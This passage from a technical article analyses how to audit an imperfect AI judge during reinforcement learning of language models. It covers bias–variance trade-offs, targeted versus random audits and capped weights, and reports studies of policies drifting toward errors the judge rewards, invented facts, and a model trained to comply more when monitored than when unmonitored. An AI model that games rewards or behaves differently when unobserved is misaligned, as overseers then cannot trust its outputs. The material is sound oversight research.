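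Because the policy's outputs change during GRPO, Frankel and colleagues re-estimate B and S at each step. They split the labelled prompts into two halves, compute g_J − g_E on each half, and use the inner product of the two results to estimate B². The estimate is unbiased before they replace negative values with zero, but it is noisy when there are few labels. It can also miss rare errors. If the judge errs on 1% of outputs, a random sample of 25 labelled outputs has a 78% chance of containing none of its errors, in which case the estimated bias is zero.

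### Combining shrinkage with targeted audits

Frankel and colleagues draw their expert labels uniformly, so their theory and results do not cover audit probabilities that follow uncertainty. Extending them to that case is an inference. For a fixed batch, multiplying the usual 1/q-weighted correction by a gives a mean squared error of (1 − a)²D² + a²V, where D is the length of the judge's error in the batch gradient and V is the audit variance. The value of a that minimizes this error is D²/(D² + V). Targeting audits by uncertainty lowers V, which raises the best a, so the developer should accept less bias.

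The same formula applies to the total reward in the earlier example with 1,000 outputs and 100 audits. Suppose all 49 of the judge's errors are wrong answers that it accepted, so D is 49. Under uniform auditing, the best weight is 0.84 and reduces the squared error from 441 to 373. Under the best audit probabilities, the best weight is 0.93 and reduces the squared error from 186 to 173. Targeting therefore helps much more than shrinkage here. A developer who combines the two also has to weight the audits by 1/q when estimating D.

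### Selecting labels without weights

A developer can remove audit noise by selecting outputs with a fixed rule, so that every q is either 0 or 1. In the example, the expert could check all 100 doubtful outputs and none of the 900 confident ones, which would correct 40 errors and leave nine. If all nine are wrong answers that the judge accepted, the total reward is too high by nine in every batch. This is less than the standard deviation of 13.6 under the best random rule, so the fixed rule is more accurate for a single batch, but the random rule is more accurate for an average over three or more batches.

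Xu and colleagues use a fixed rule of this kind during training. They measure the reward model's uncertainty about a pair of answers by the pair's distance from the model's training data. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and slower language model, judges the pair, and its verdict replaces the reward model's score. Other pairs keep the reward model's score.

On RM-Bench, a test of preference judgments, the reward model alone was 68.0% accurate. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the stronger judge raised accuracy to 81.9%. Sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%, and sending all pairs raised it to 88.1%. Keeping the reward model's scores on the other 56% lowered accuracy by about six points compared with sending every pair to the stronger judge.

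The stronger judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, an easier test, checking the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. Checking a random 42% took almost the same time and gave 89.1%. Choosing pairs by uncertainty therefore gained 1.5 points over random choice at about equal time, compared with 2.4 points at an equal number of checks.

Xu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with these rewards and measured how often its answers won comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the stronger judge checked the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it checked about as many pairs chosen at random. These differences are small. With fewer checks, random selection gave a lower win rate (26.5%) than no checks, which suggests that runs vary by a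 point or two.

The remaining bias is the reward model's whole error on the pairs that the stronger judge never sees.

### Discarding outputs that nobody checks

Wang and colleagues, who measured how far an expert label moves the advantages, turned that measure into a usable selection method called CARE. As before, the judge is a majority vote among the policy's own answers. CARE sorts prompts in two steps before buying any labels:

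1. A small neural network predicts whether the majority answer is correct, using the policy's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their lengths. The prompts with the highest predicted reliability keep the majority answer, and their advantages are multiplied by the predicted probability that it is right.
2. For the other prompts, a second network predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which determines the expected change in the advantages. The expert labels the prompts with the largest expected change, up to the budget, and training discards the rest.

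The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with expert labels for 20% of prompts.

| Model size | Majority vote only | Random labels | CARE | Labels for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

CARE even did better than choosing labels by the true change in the advantages, probably because it discards some prompts. The runs that chose labels at random or by the true change kept the majority answer on every unlabelled prompt. When Wang and colleagues left those prompts out, the other selection methods improved too. CARE's gain therefore comes from both better label choice and the removal of bad rewards, and only label choice depends on predicting where a label matters most.

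Discarding prompts removes the bias from the judge's errors on them but introduces another, because the policy learns nothing from those prompts, which are the ones that are difficult for it. With a reliable share of 25%, the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, training discards 55% of prompts. On the prompts it keeps without labels, a wrong majority answer still gets a positive reward, which is only slightly reduced if the predicted reliability is high. New expert labels go only to prompts that the first network classified as unreliable, so they cannot show where that network is overconfident.

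### Estimating the judge's error rate

Another way to use a few checks is to estimate how often the judge errs and adjust every reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* does this for a rule-based checker that often rejects correct mathematics answers because of their format. A small language model rechecks a uniformly random share q of the rejected answers. Dividing the number it overturns by q estimates how many correct answers the checker rejected, M. If the checker accepted P answers, the estimated rate at which it rejects correct ones is

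ρ = M/(M + P).

The policy gradient then weights accepted answers by ρ and rejected ones by ρ − 1, so ρ = 0.2 gives weights of 0.2 and −0.8. The program skips GRPO's normalization, which would cancel the adjustment.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with training on the checker's verdicts for all four models tested. Overturning rejections directly, without estimating a rate, did worse than using the unmodified checker for three of the four models.

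The gain more likely came from replacing GRPO's normalized advantages with a fixed baseline than from the estimated rate. The two weights always differ by 1, so each weight is the checker's 0-or-1 reward minus the constant 1 − ρ. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected policy gradient, so ρ does not affect its direction. This fits the paper's robustness test, where supplying rates from 0.1 to 0.3 when the true rate was 0.2 made little difference.

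All the bias that varies between outputs therefore remains. If the checker rejects 45% of correct answers in one format and 5% in another, the policy still gets a higher average reward for the second format. The method also counts every accepted answer as correct, so it doesn't correct wrong answers that the checker accepted. The developer could instead use the same rechecks in the corrected reward, multiplying the correction for each overturned rejection by 1/q. This would remove the format bias on average, except for any caused by the rechecking model's own mistakes, but it would add noise.

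### A bias that grows during training

The main objection to accepting bias is that training can increase it by making accepted errors more common. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode run without audits, accepted errors rose from about 24% of outputs to 53% within 40 steps.

If the judge's gradient bias grows in proportion to that share, and B was 0.12 at the start, the best weight a* rises from 0.5 to 0.83. A weight of 0.5 halved the squared error at the start, but a developer who keeps it now has a squared error of about 0.021, compared with 0.0144 for the unbiased estimator.

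Wang and colleagues observed this feedback when they trained only on majority answers. Accuracy improved and then collapsed, and the share of correct majority answers had been falling before the collapse. Training stayed stable when they removed the wrong majority answers, so those errors seem to have caused the collapse.

Good early results can also hide the problem when some outputs are audited. Li and colleagues ran the fewest-first rule with only 10% of accepted outputs audited, but with a much heavier penalty for caught errors. Accepted errors fell to 2% around steps 16 to 20, so a developer who stopped measuring at step 20 would have judged the audit budget sufficient. Accepted errors then rose to 10% by the last five of the 40 steps, and reached 45% within ten steps when training continued with a fresh optimizer.

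A fixed selection rule is especially vulnerable to changes in the judge's error rate. In the 1,000-output example, suppose the error rate on confident outputs rises from 1% to 3%. If the expert checks only doubtful outputs, the remaining error grows from 9 to 27 per batch, and no audit would show the increase. The random rule that was best for the original rates would now have a standard deviation of about 21. It would also find almost two errors per batch among the confident outputs, up from about 0.6, so the developer could notice the change and adjust.

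ABC-Align has some protection because it keeps estimating the bias from new expert labels. But Frankel and colleagues held the reward model's noise level fixed in the GRPO experiment and did not test a judge that the policy had learned to exploit.

### Conditions that favour each choice

The effect of the audit budget depends on the kind of bias. For ABC-Align, fewer expert labels mean more noise and a stronger case for relying on the judge. With 2,500 labels per update instead of 25, the correction would warrant a weight of 0.92 even for the judge with a bias of 0.04 in the earlier table. But for rules that select outputs without weighting them, a smaller budget leaves more errors uncorrected, as it did for the fewest-first rule on LeetCode.

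A judge's bias, B, depends on the direction of its errors as well as their frequency. A fairly inaccurate judge may have a small B if its errors point in different directions, because they can largely cancel in the gradient. If the errors all favour one kind of wrong output, B can be large even when the judge is usually right. For a single update, relying on the judge alone gives a smaller error than the best unbiased correction when B² is below S/n. If the same bias persists for T updates, the threshold falls to about S/(nT).

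Accepting bias is safest when the outputs come from a fixed dataset, as in reward-model training and DPO, because the policy cannot shift towards outputs that the judge misjudges. In reinforcement learning, the developer needs continuing evidence that the bias is stable. A developer who audits ten random outputs per batch from those the judge is confident about would find an error about once in ten batches if the error rate is 1%, and about once per batch if it is 10%.

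Mean squared error also doesn't distinguish between kinds of judge error. A slight preference for long answers may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning. But if an undetected error would lead the policy to disable tests or give dangerous medical advice, the developer has good reason to accept noisier updates. Every output where that could happen should then have a positive audit probability q and the full weight 1/q.

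## Can the policy learn which outputs attract scrutiny?

If the update is linear and uses full audit weights, the policy gains nothing on average by avoiding audits, because an error's expected reward is the same however rarely the expert checks it. Otherwise, when audit probabilities differ between outputs, training might steer the policy towards errors that the expert rarely sees.

### Why avoiding audits earns nothing on average

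As explained earlier, the average update equals that of a full audit when the advantages are linear in the rewards. In symbols, let A_i = Σ_j M_ij R_j, where R_j is the corrected reward of output j and the weights M_ij are fixed before the draw. Each R_j averages Y_j, so the average update is

E[Σ_i A_i s_i] = Σ_i Σ_j M_ij E[R_j] s_i = Σ_i Σ_j M_ij Y_j s_i,

which does not contain q. This is true for every batch the policy could write, so it is also true on average over batches, even though the policy's own outputs determine the audit probabilities. If the policy shifts from a closely audited output to a rarely audited one with the same expert label, its expected reward does not change.

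The rarely audited error has a more variable reward, but this variance doesn't change the average update when the update is linear in the reward.

### How the incentive returns

The proof requires every q to be positive, because an error the expert never checks keeps the judge's full score. Correcting other errors may not help. Moya and colleagues point out that pushing the policy away from errors the expert has seen need not push it away from the rest.

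Capping the weights also restores the incentive. Suppose the judge scores a wrong output at f = 1, the expert would score it at Y = 0, and the audit probability q is 0.01385, as for the confident outputs under the overconfident error model in the earlier 1,000-output example. The full weight is about 72, so the reward is 1 without an audit and about −71 with one, and it averages 0. If the developer caps weights at 20, the reward with an audit is −19 and the average rises to 1 − 20 × 0.01385 ≈ 0.72. The wrong output then gets a higher average reward than an honest output that both the judge and the expert score at 0.6. The cap would have to be at least 29 for the honest output to get more.

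Below the cap, the error's expected reward also rises as the audit probability q falls, and halving q would raise it to 0.86. Training therefore favours whichever of two equally wrong outputs has the lower predicted risk under the error model.

Fixed rewards for caught errors have the same effect if the developer does not weight them by 1/q. The table gives the expected reward of the same error under four schemes and the audit probability at which the error starts to earn less than the honest output.

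| Treatment of a caught error | Expected reward, q = 0.01385 | Expected reward, q = 0.1 | Honest output earns more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0 | 0 | q is positive |
| Weight capped at 20 | 0.72 | 0 | q is above 0.02 |
| Fixed reward of −1, no weight | 0.97 | 0.80 | q is above 0.2 |
| Expert label replaces score, no weight | 0.99 | 0.90 | q is above 0.4 |

Nonlinear updates can also favour rarely audited errors. Suppose an output's gradient vector has length 1 before it is multiplied by the reward, and clipping limits the product to length 10. At q = 0.1, a caught error has a reward of −9, which clipping doesn't change, so the average push towards the error is zero. At q = 0.01385, the reward is −71, which clipping reduces to an effective −10, so the average push is +0.85. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a similar effect, because it limits how negative a caught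 error's advantage can be, however large its weight.

### Before the first audit

Even when the incentive is zero on average, errors can spread by chance. At q = 0.01385, the probability that the expert catches none of 50 such errors is (1 − 0.01385)^50, or about one half. Until the expert catches one, training rewards all of them as good outputs.

A policy that chooses between this error and the honest output worth 0.6 might start by writing the error 10% of the time. Training updates the gap between the two logits after every output, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a baseline of 0.6. An unaudited error has an advantage of +0.4, and a caught error has an advantage of about −72. After 50 unaudited errors, the policy writes the error about 21% of the time. The first caught error then cuts this to about 1.5%.

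In this small example, the correction more than reverses the drift. In a language model, however, a single very large update also changes behaviour on other prompts. If the developer clips the update to prevent this, part of the drift remains.

The drift makes detection more likely. Each error has its own chance of being audited, so a policy that makes errors twice as often will, on average, be caught twice as often if the audit probability q stays the same.

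If the number of audits per batch is fixed, q for confident outputs can even rise as they become more common. In the 1,000-output example, suppose the number of doubtful outputs falls from 100 to 50. The overconfident error model would send all 50 to the expert, and the remaining 50 audits would go to the 950 confident outputs, raising their q from 0.014 to 0.053. If the developer instead audits only outputs above a fixed level of uncertainty, the number of audits falls as doubtful outputs become less common.

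### Drift towards errors that the judge rewards

A policy can move towards errors that escape audits without learning anything about the audits. Ordinary training on the judge's scores is enough. Moya and colleagues show this with a policy that has one logit each for a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer. If their probabilities are p_C, p_E and p_R, training with exact gradients changes the log of the ratio p_E/p_C at a rate of

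p_R (p_E − p_C).

If the policy writes the error 30% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time, the error becomes more likely relative to the correct answer, even though the judge gives both the same reward.

The judge may also score some errors higher than honest answers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies. The judges were small reward models built on the same two model families, and the average score of two larger reward models served as the expert. After training without audits, the researchers asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about some 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist.

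| Policy | Judge in training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen-based judge gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty, and policies trained with it invented more. The Llama-based judge did not score invented details higher on the Qwen policy's outputs from before training. Policies trained with the Llama-based judge learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up.

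Neither judge clearly rewarded or punished answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion, although the expert scored them much lower. These answers persisted through training but did not become more common. The policies therefore moved towards errors that a judge rewarded, but not towards those it merely did not punish.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how confident the judges were in these scores. If a judge is confident about the errors it rewards too highly, an audit rule based on its confidence will send few of them to the expert while training makes them more common.

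Audits can also raise the share of errors made on outputs the judge is confident about, because they remove more of the other errors. In the 1,000-output example, the judge makes 9 errors on outputs it is confident about and 40 on outputs it is doubtful about, so the first group accounts for 18% of its errors. If audits eliminate three quarters of the errors in the second group and none in the first, that share rises to 47%. A developer who saw only this share might suspect that the policy had learned to avoid audits, even though it had not shifted towards errors the judge is confident about.

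### Learning where the audits fall

The claim that the policy has learned to depend on q is stronger, because it means the audit rule itself changed what the policy writes. To detect this, a researcher has to compare policies trained with the same judge under different audit rules.

Wang and colleagues made such a comparison with Qwen policies and the Qwen-based judge over 600 training steps. In the targeted runs, the expert checked an output whenever this judge scored it higher than the Llama-based judge by more than a fixed threshold, so the audit probability was 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. An audited output received the expert's score, minus a penalty of 20 times any overscoring by the Qwen-based judge beyond a set tolerance. These runs used no audit weights.

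This rule gives the policy a very strong incentive to stay below the threshold. If the judge scores an output too high by half a standard deviation more than the tolerance, crossing the threshold lowers its reward by more than 10 standard deviations.

To test whether the policy responded to the audit threshold, the researchers used a method from tax economics, where reported incomes often bunch just below the level at which a higher tax rate begins. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of disagreement between the two judges, leaving out a narrow window just below the threshold, and compared the number of outputs in that window with the curve's prediction. With targeted audits, the window held 3.7% more outputs than predicted. With random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.6.

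This is a first sign of learned dependence, but the data are also compatible with no dependence. Any avoidance of audits was small compared with the policy's general drift, which moved the two judges' scores further apart and raised the share of audited outputs from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Large-scale avoidance would have lowered that share.

The LeetCode runs of Li and colleagues show a larger shift that might look like avoidance. In some of them, a caught error received the same reward as an honest failure, a weaker penalty than the reflected one. As accepted errors spread in the runs with this weaker penalty, the share of these errors in groups with at least 12 of 16 outputs accepted rose from about half to over 80%. One of these runs audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs at each step, so its errors seem to have moved to groups the expert did not check.

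This does not prove avoidance, because the same shift would happen without any response to the audits. When errors spread, the judge accepts more outputs, and these fill most of the places in most groups. In the last ten steps of that run, 46% of outputs were accepted errors and 40% were correct, an average of almost 14 accepted outputs per group. In a run with no audits, the average was over 14.

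A run that audited eight random groups per step with the same penalty ended with 42% accepted errors, close to the 46% under targeted audits. If the policy had learned to exploit the targeting, the gap would probably have been larger. The policy also writes each output without seeing the others in its group, so it cannot react directly to how many of those the judge will accept.

Errors survived in both runs because of the weak penalty, which can leave a fully audited group with no effect on the update while errors in unaudited groups still receive positive advantages. When Li and colleagues audited the same eight groups with the reflected penalty instead, accepted errors fell to 0.04% and disappeared before they could spread to the crowded groups.

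A better test of avoidance would compare targeted and random audits at times when the overall error rates are equal, and check whether errors are more concentrated where q is low under targeted audits.

### Deliberate avoidance

Deliberate avoidance would require a policy that reasons about oversight and changes its behaviour because of it. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model certain traits, including a strong goal of helping users and knowledge of how monitoring works, then rewarded it for following company rules that conflicted with this goal. Every training episode was monitored, and the model could find this out from a file. Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. A control model without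 the implanted traits mostly showed no such effect.

The experiment did not involve audit probabilities, and its model could read whether anyone was watching. An audit scheme can withhold this information by making the random draw only after the output is complete. The policy could still learn which kinds of outputs the expert usually checks, but none of the audit experiments described here shows a policy doing this deliberately.

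### What audits of people suggest

Economists and computer scientists have studied similar problems with people who know the audit rule. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model applicants who may lie about themselves to get a larger payment, for example by understating their savings to qualify for benefits. The applicants see the probability p_k of auditing each claim k. If a claim pays b_k and a caught liar loses d_k, lying is worth

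b_k − p_k d_k

on average, and applicants who lie choose the claim for which this is highest. In one example, an honest claim pays 1, a false one pays 2 and being caught costs 4. Lying stops being worthwhile when the audit probability exceeds 1/4.

Das and colleagues show that near-optimal audit rules make lying roughly equally profitable across the claims worth auditing. To hold this payoff at u, the auditor sets p_k = (b_k − u)/d_k. If one claim offered liars a clearly better payoff, they would all switch to it, and audits of the others would be partly wasted.

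The corrected reward equalizes payoffs automatically because the penalty for a caught error, (f − Y)/q, grows as the audit probability q falls. With fixed penalties, the developer would have to set q for each kind of output according to how much the policy could gain from an error there.

A uniform audit rate with fixed penalties is unlikely to deter everyone. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who game a firm's decisions and differ in how much they lose when caught. Each person stops once the audit rate times this loss reaches a certain level, so raising the rate first deters those with the most to lose. If audits cost anything, the firm should stop short of eliminating all gaming. So for a developer with fixed penalties, a uniform rate high enough to stop most errors may still leave the most profitable ones.

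In theory, a developer could deter errors cheaply by combining rare audits with large penalties. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the audit probability while keeping the probability times the penalty constant. They measured how often two language-model judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Audits | Share of outputs audited | Fine multiplier | Win rate |
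|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Above disagreement threshold | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every output | 100% | None | 75.7% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. The researchers attribute part of the difference to noise, because the most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits and −7.5 with 20%. More frequent audits also put more of the expert's scores into training. To check how much this mattered, the researchers ran 5% audits without fines, which raised the win rate only to 68.0%.

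Targeted audits gave the highest win rate of the partial schemes but used more audits than the 5% random scheme. Per thousand audits, both schemes raised the win rate by about the same amount. This comparison is direct training evidence on auditing by judge disagreement, but with a hard threshold and fixed fines, so it does not test the best audit probabilities with full weights.

Models of strategic people overstate how quickly a policy in training would learn to exploit an audit rule. The applicants in Das and colleagues' model see the rule and respond to it immediately, while a policy changes only through the rewards it receives. If audits are rare, the policy needs many outputs before their effect on its rewards becomes clear. But it also produces far more outputs than the number of claims any applicant files, so it can eventually respond to small differences in average reward.

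### Risk and chance in tax audits

Tax authorities have long combined targeting with random selection. Every year, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) draws a random sample of about 15,000 returns, at different rates for different groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. To recover money, it separately audits returns with a high predicted risk. It fits the main risk model only to the random audits, so the training data continues to include returns that look safe.

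Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one sample could serve both purposes. Their method sorts tax returns into bins by predicted risk, chooses riskier bins more often, and draws a return at random from the chosen bin. It can set a minimum probability for each bin. They weight the results by the inverse of the selection probabilities, as in the corrected reward.

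The simulated audits used IRS data from 2006 to 2014, with 600 returns chosen a year from more than 10,000. The table compares two settings of the method with choosing the highest-risk returns and choosing purely at random. The bias is the average error in the estimate of under-reported tax, and the spread is its standard deviation over 20 repetitions.

| Selection | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
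|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Risk-weighted, first setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Risk-weighted, second setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Random selection within the bins cost little revenue and removed nearly all the bias. But the estimates were noisier than those from purely random audits, because the method was tuned to find large amounts of unpaid tax.

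The experiment does not show whether the mixed rule deters evasion, because the taxpayers had filed their returns years before and could not respond to the rule. Henderson and colleagues leave the effect of audit rules on evasion to other work.

### Floors, random draws and retraining

A floor on q shortens the time before the first audit and can make a cap on the weights harmless. With a floor of 0.05, the chance that 50 errors like the one in the worked case all go unaudited falls from about 50% to 8%. The floor also keeps every weight at or below 20, so a cap of 20 never changes a correction and the error again earns 0 on average.

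A low floor does not remove the incentive if caught errors get a fixed reward. With a reward of −1 and a floor of 0.05, the same error still earns up to 0.9. The developer then needs full weights or a much higher floor. A floor also doesn't eliminate the distortion from an update that clips or normalizes the corrections, but it reduces the distortion by making the corrections smaller.

If audits are drawn at random with a probability q that rises gradually with uncertainty, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold, a small change in an output can no longer take it from certain detection to none. But randomness alone does not remove the incentive to avoid audits, since the draw in the capped example was random too. The average reward still depends on q unless the weights cancel that dependence.

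Frequent retraining addresses a different problem, that the error model goes out of date as the policy changes. Moya and colleagues note that a correction opposing errors under one policy can weaken or even reverse under a later one.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) also argues against fixed oversight. It proposes jointly setting the rewards of a model that solves tasks and a model that audits it, so that the solver cannot exploit fixed weaknesses in the auditor. A corrected reward depends less on a good auditor model, because with full weights and a linear update, a poor choice of q does not give the policy an incentive to make errors.

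Retraining helps only if the audits include the new errors. Suppose the judge's error rate on the 900 confident outputs rises from 1% to 5%. With q at 0.01385, the expert checks about 12 of these outputs per batch and finds an error in fewer than half of the batches. Refitting the error model after every batch would add little, because the model would have almost no new errors to learn from. With a floor of 0.05 on q, the expert checks 45 confident outputs and finds two or three errors per batch.

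Labelling delays also limit retraining. Henderson and colleagues assumed that audit results arrive a year late, so the model that selected returns in 2008 could use audits only up to 2006. If expert labels take ten updates to arrive, the error model always describes the policy as it was at least ten updates earlier, so the floor and the full weights have to protect training in the meantime.
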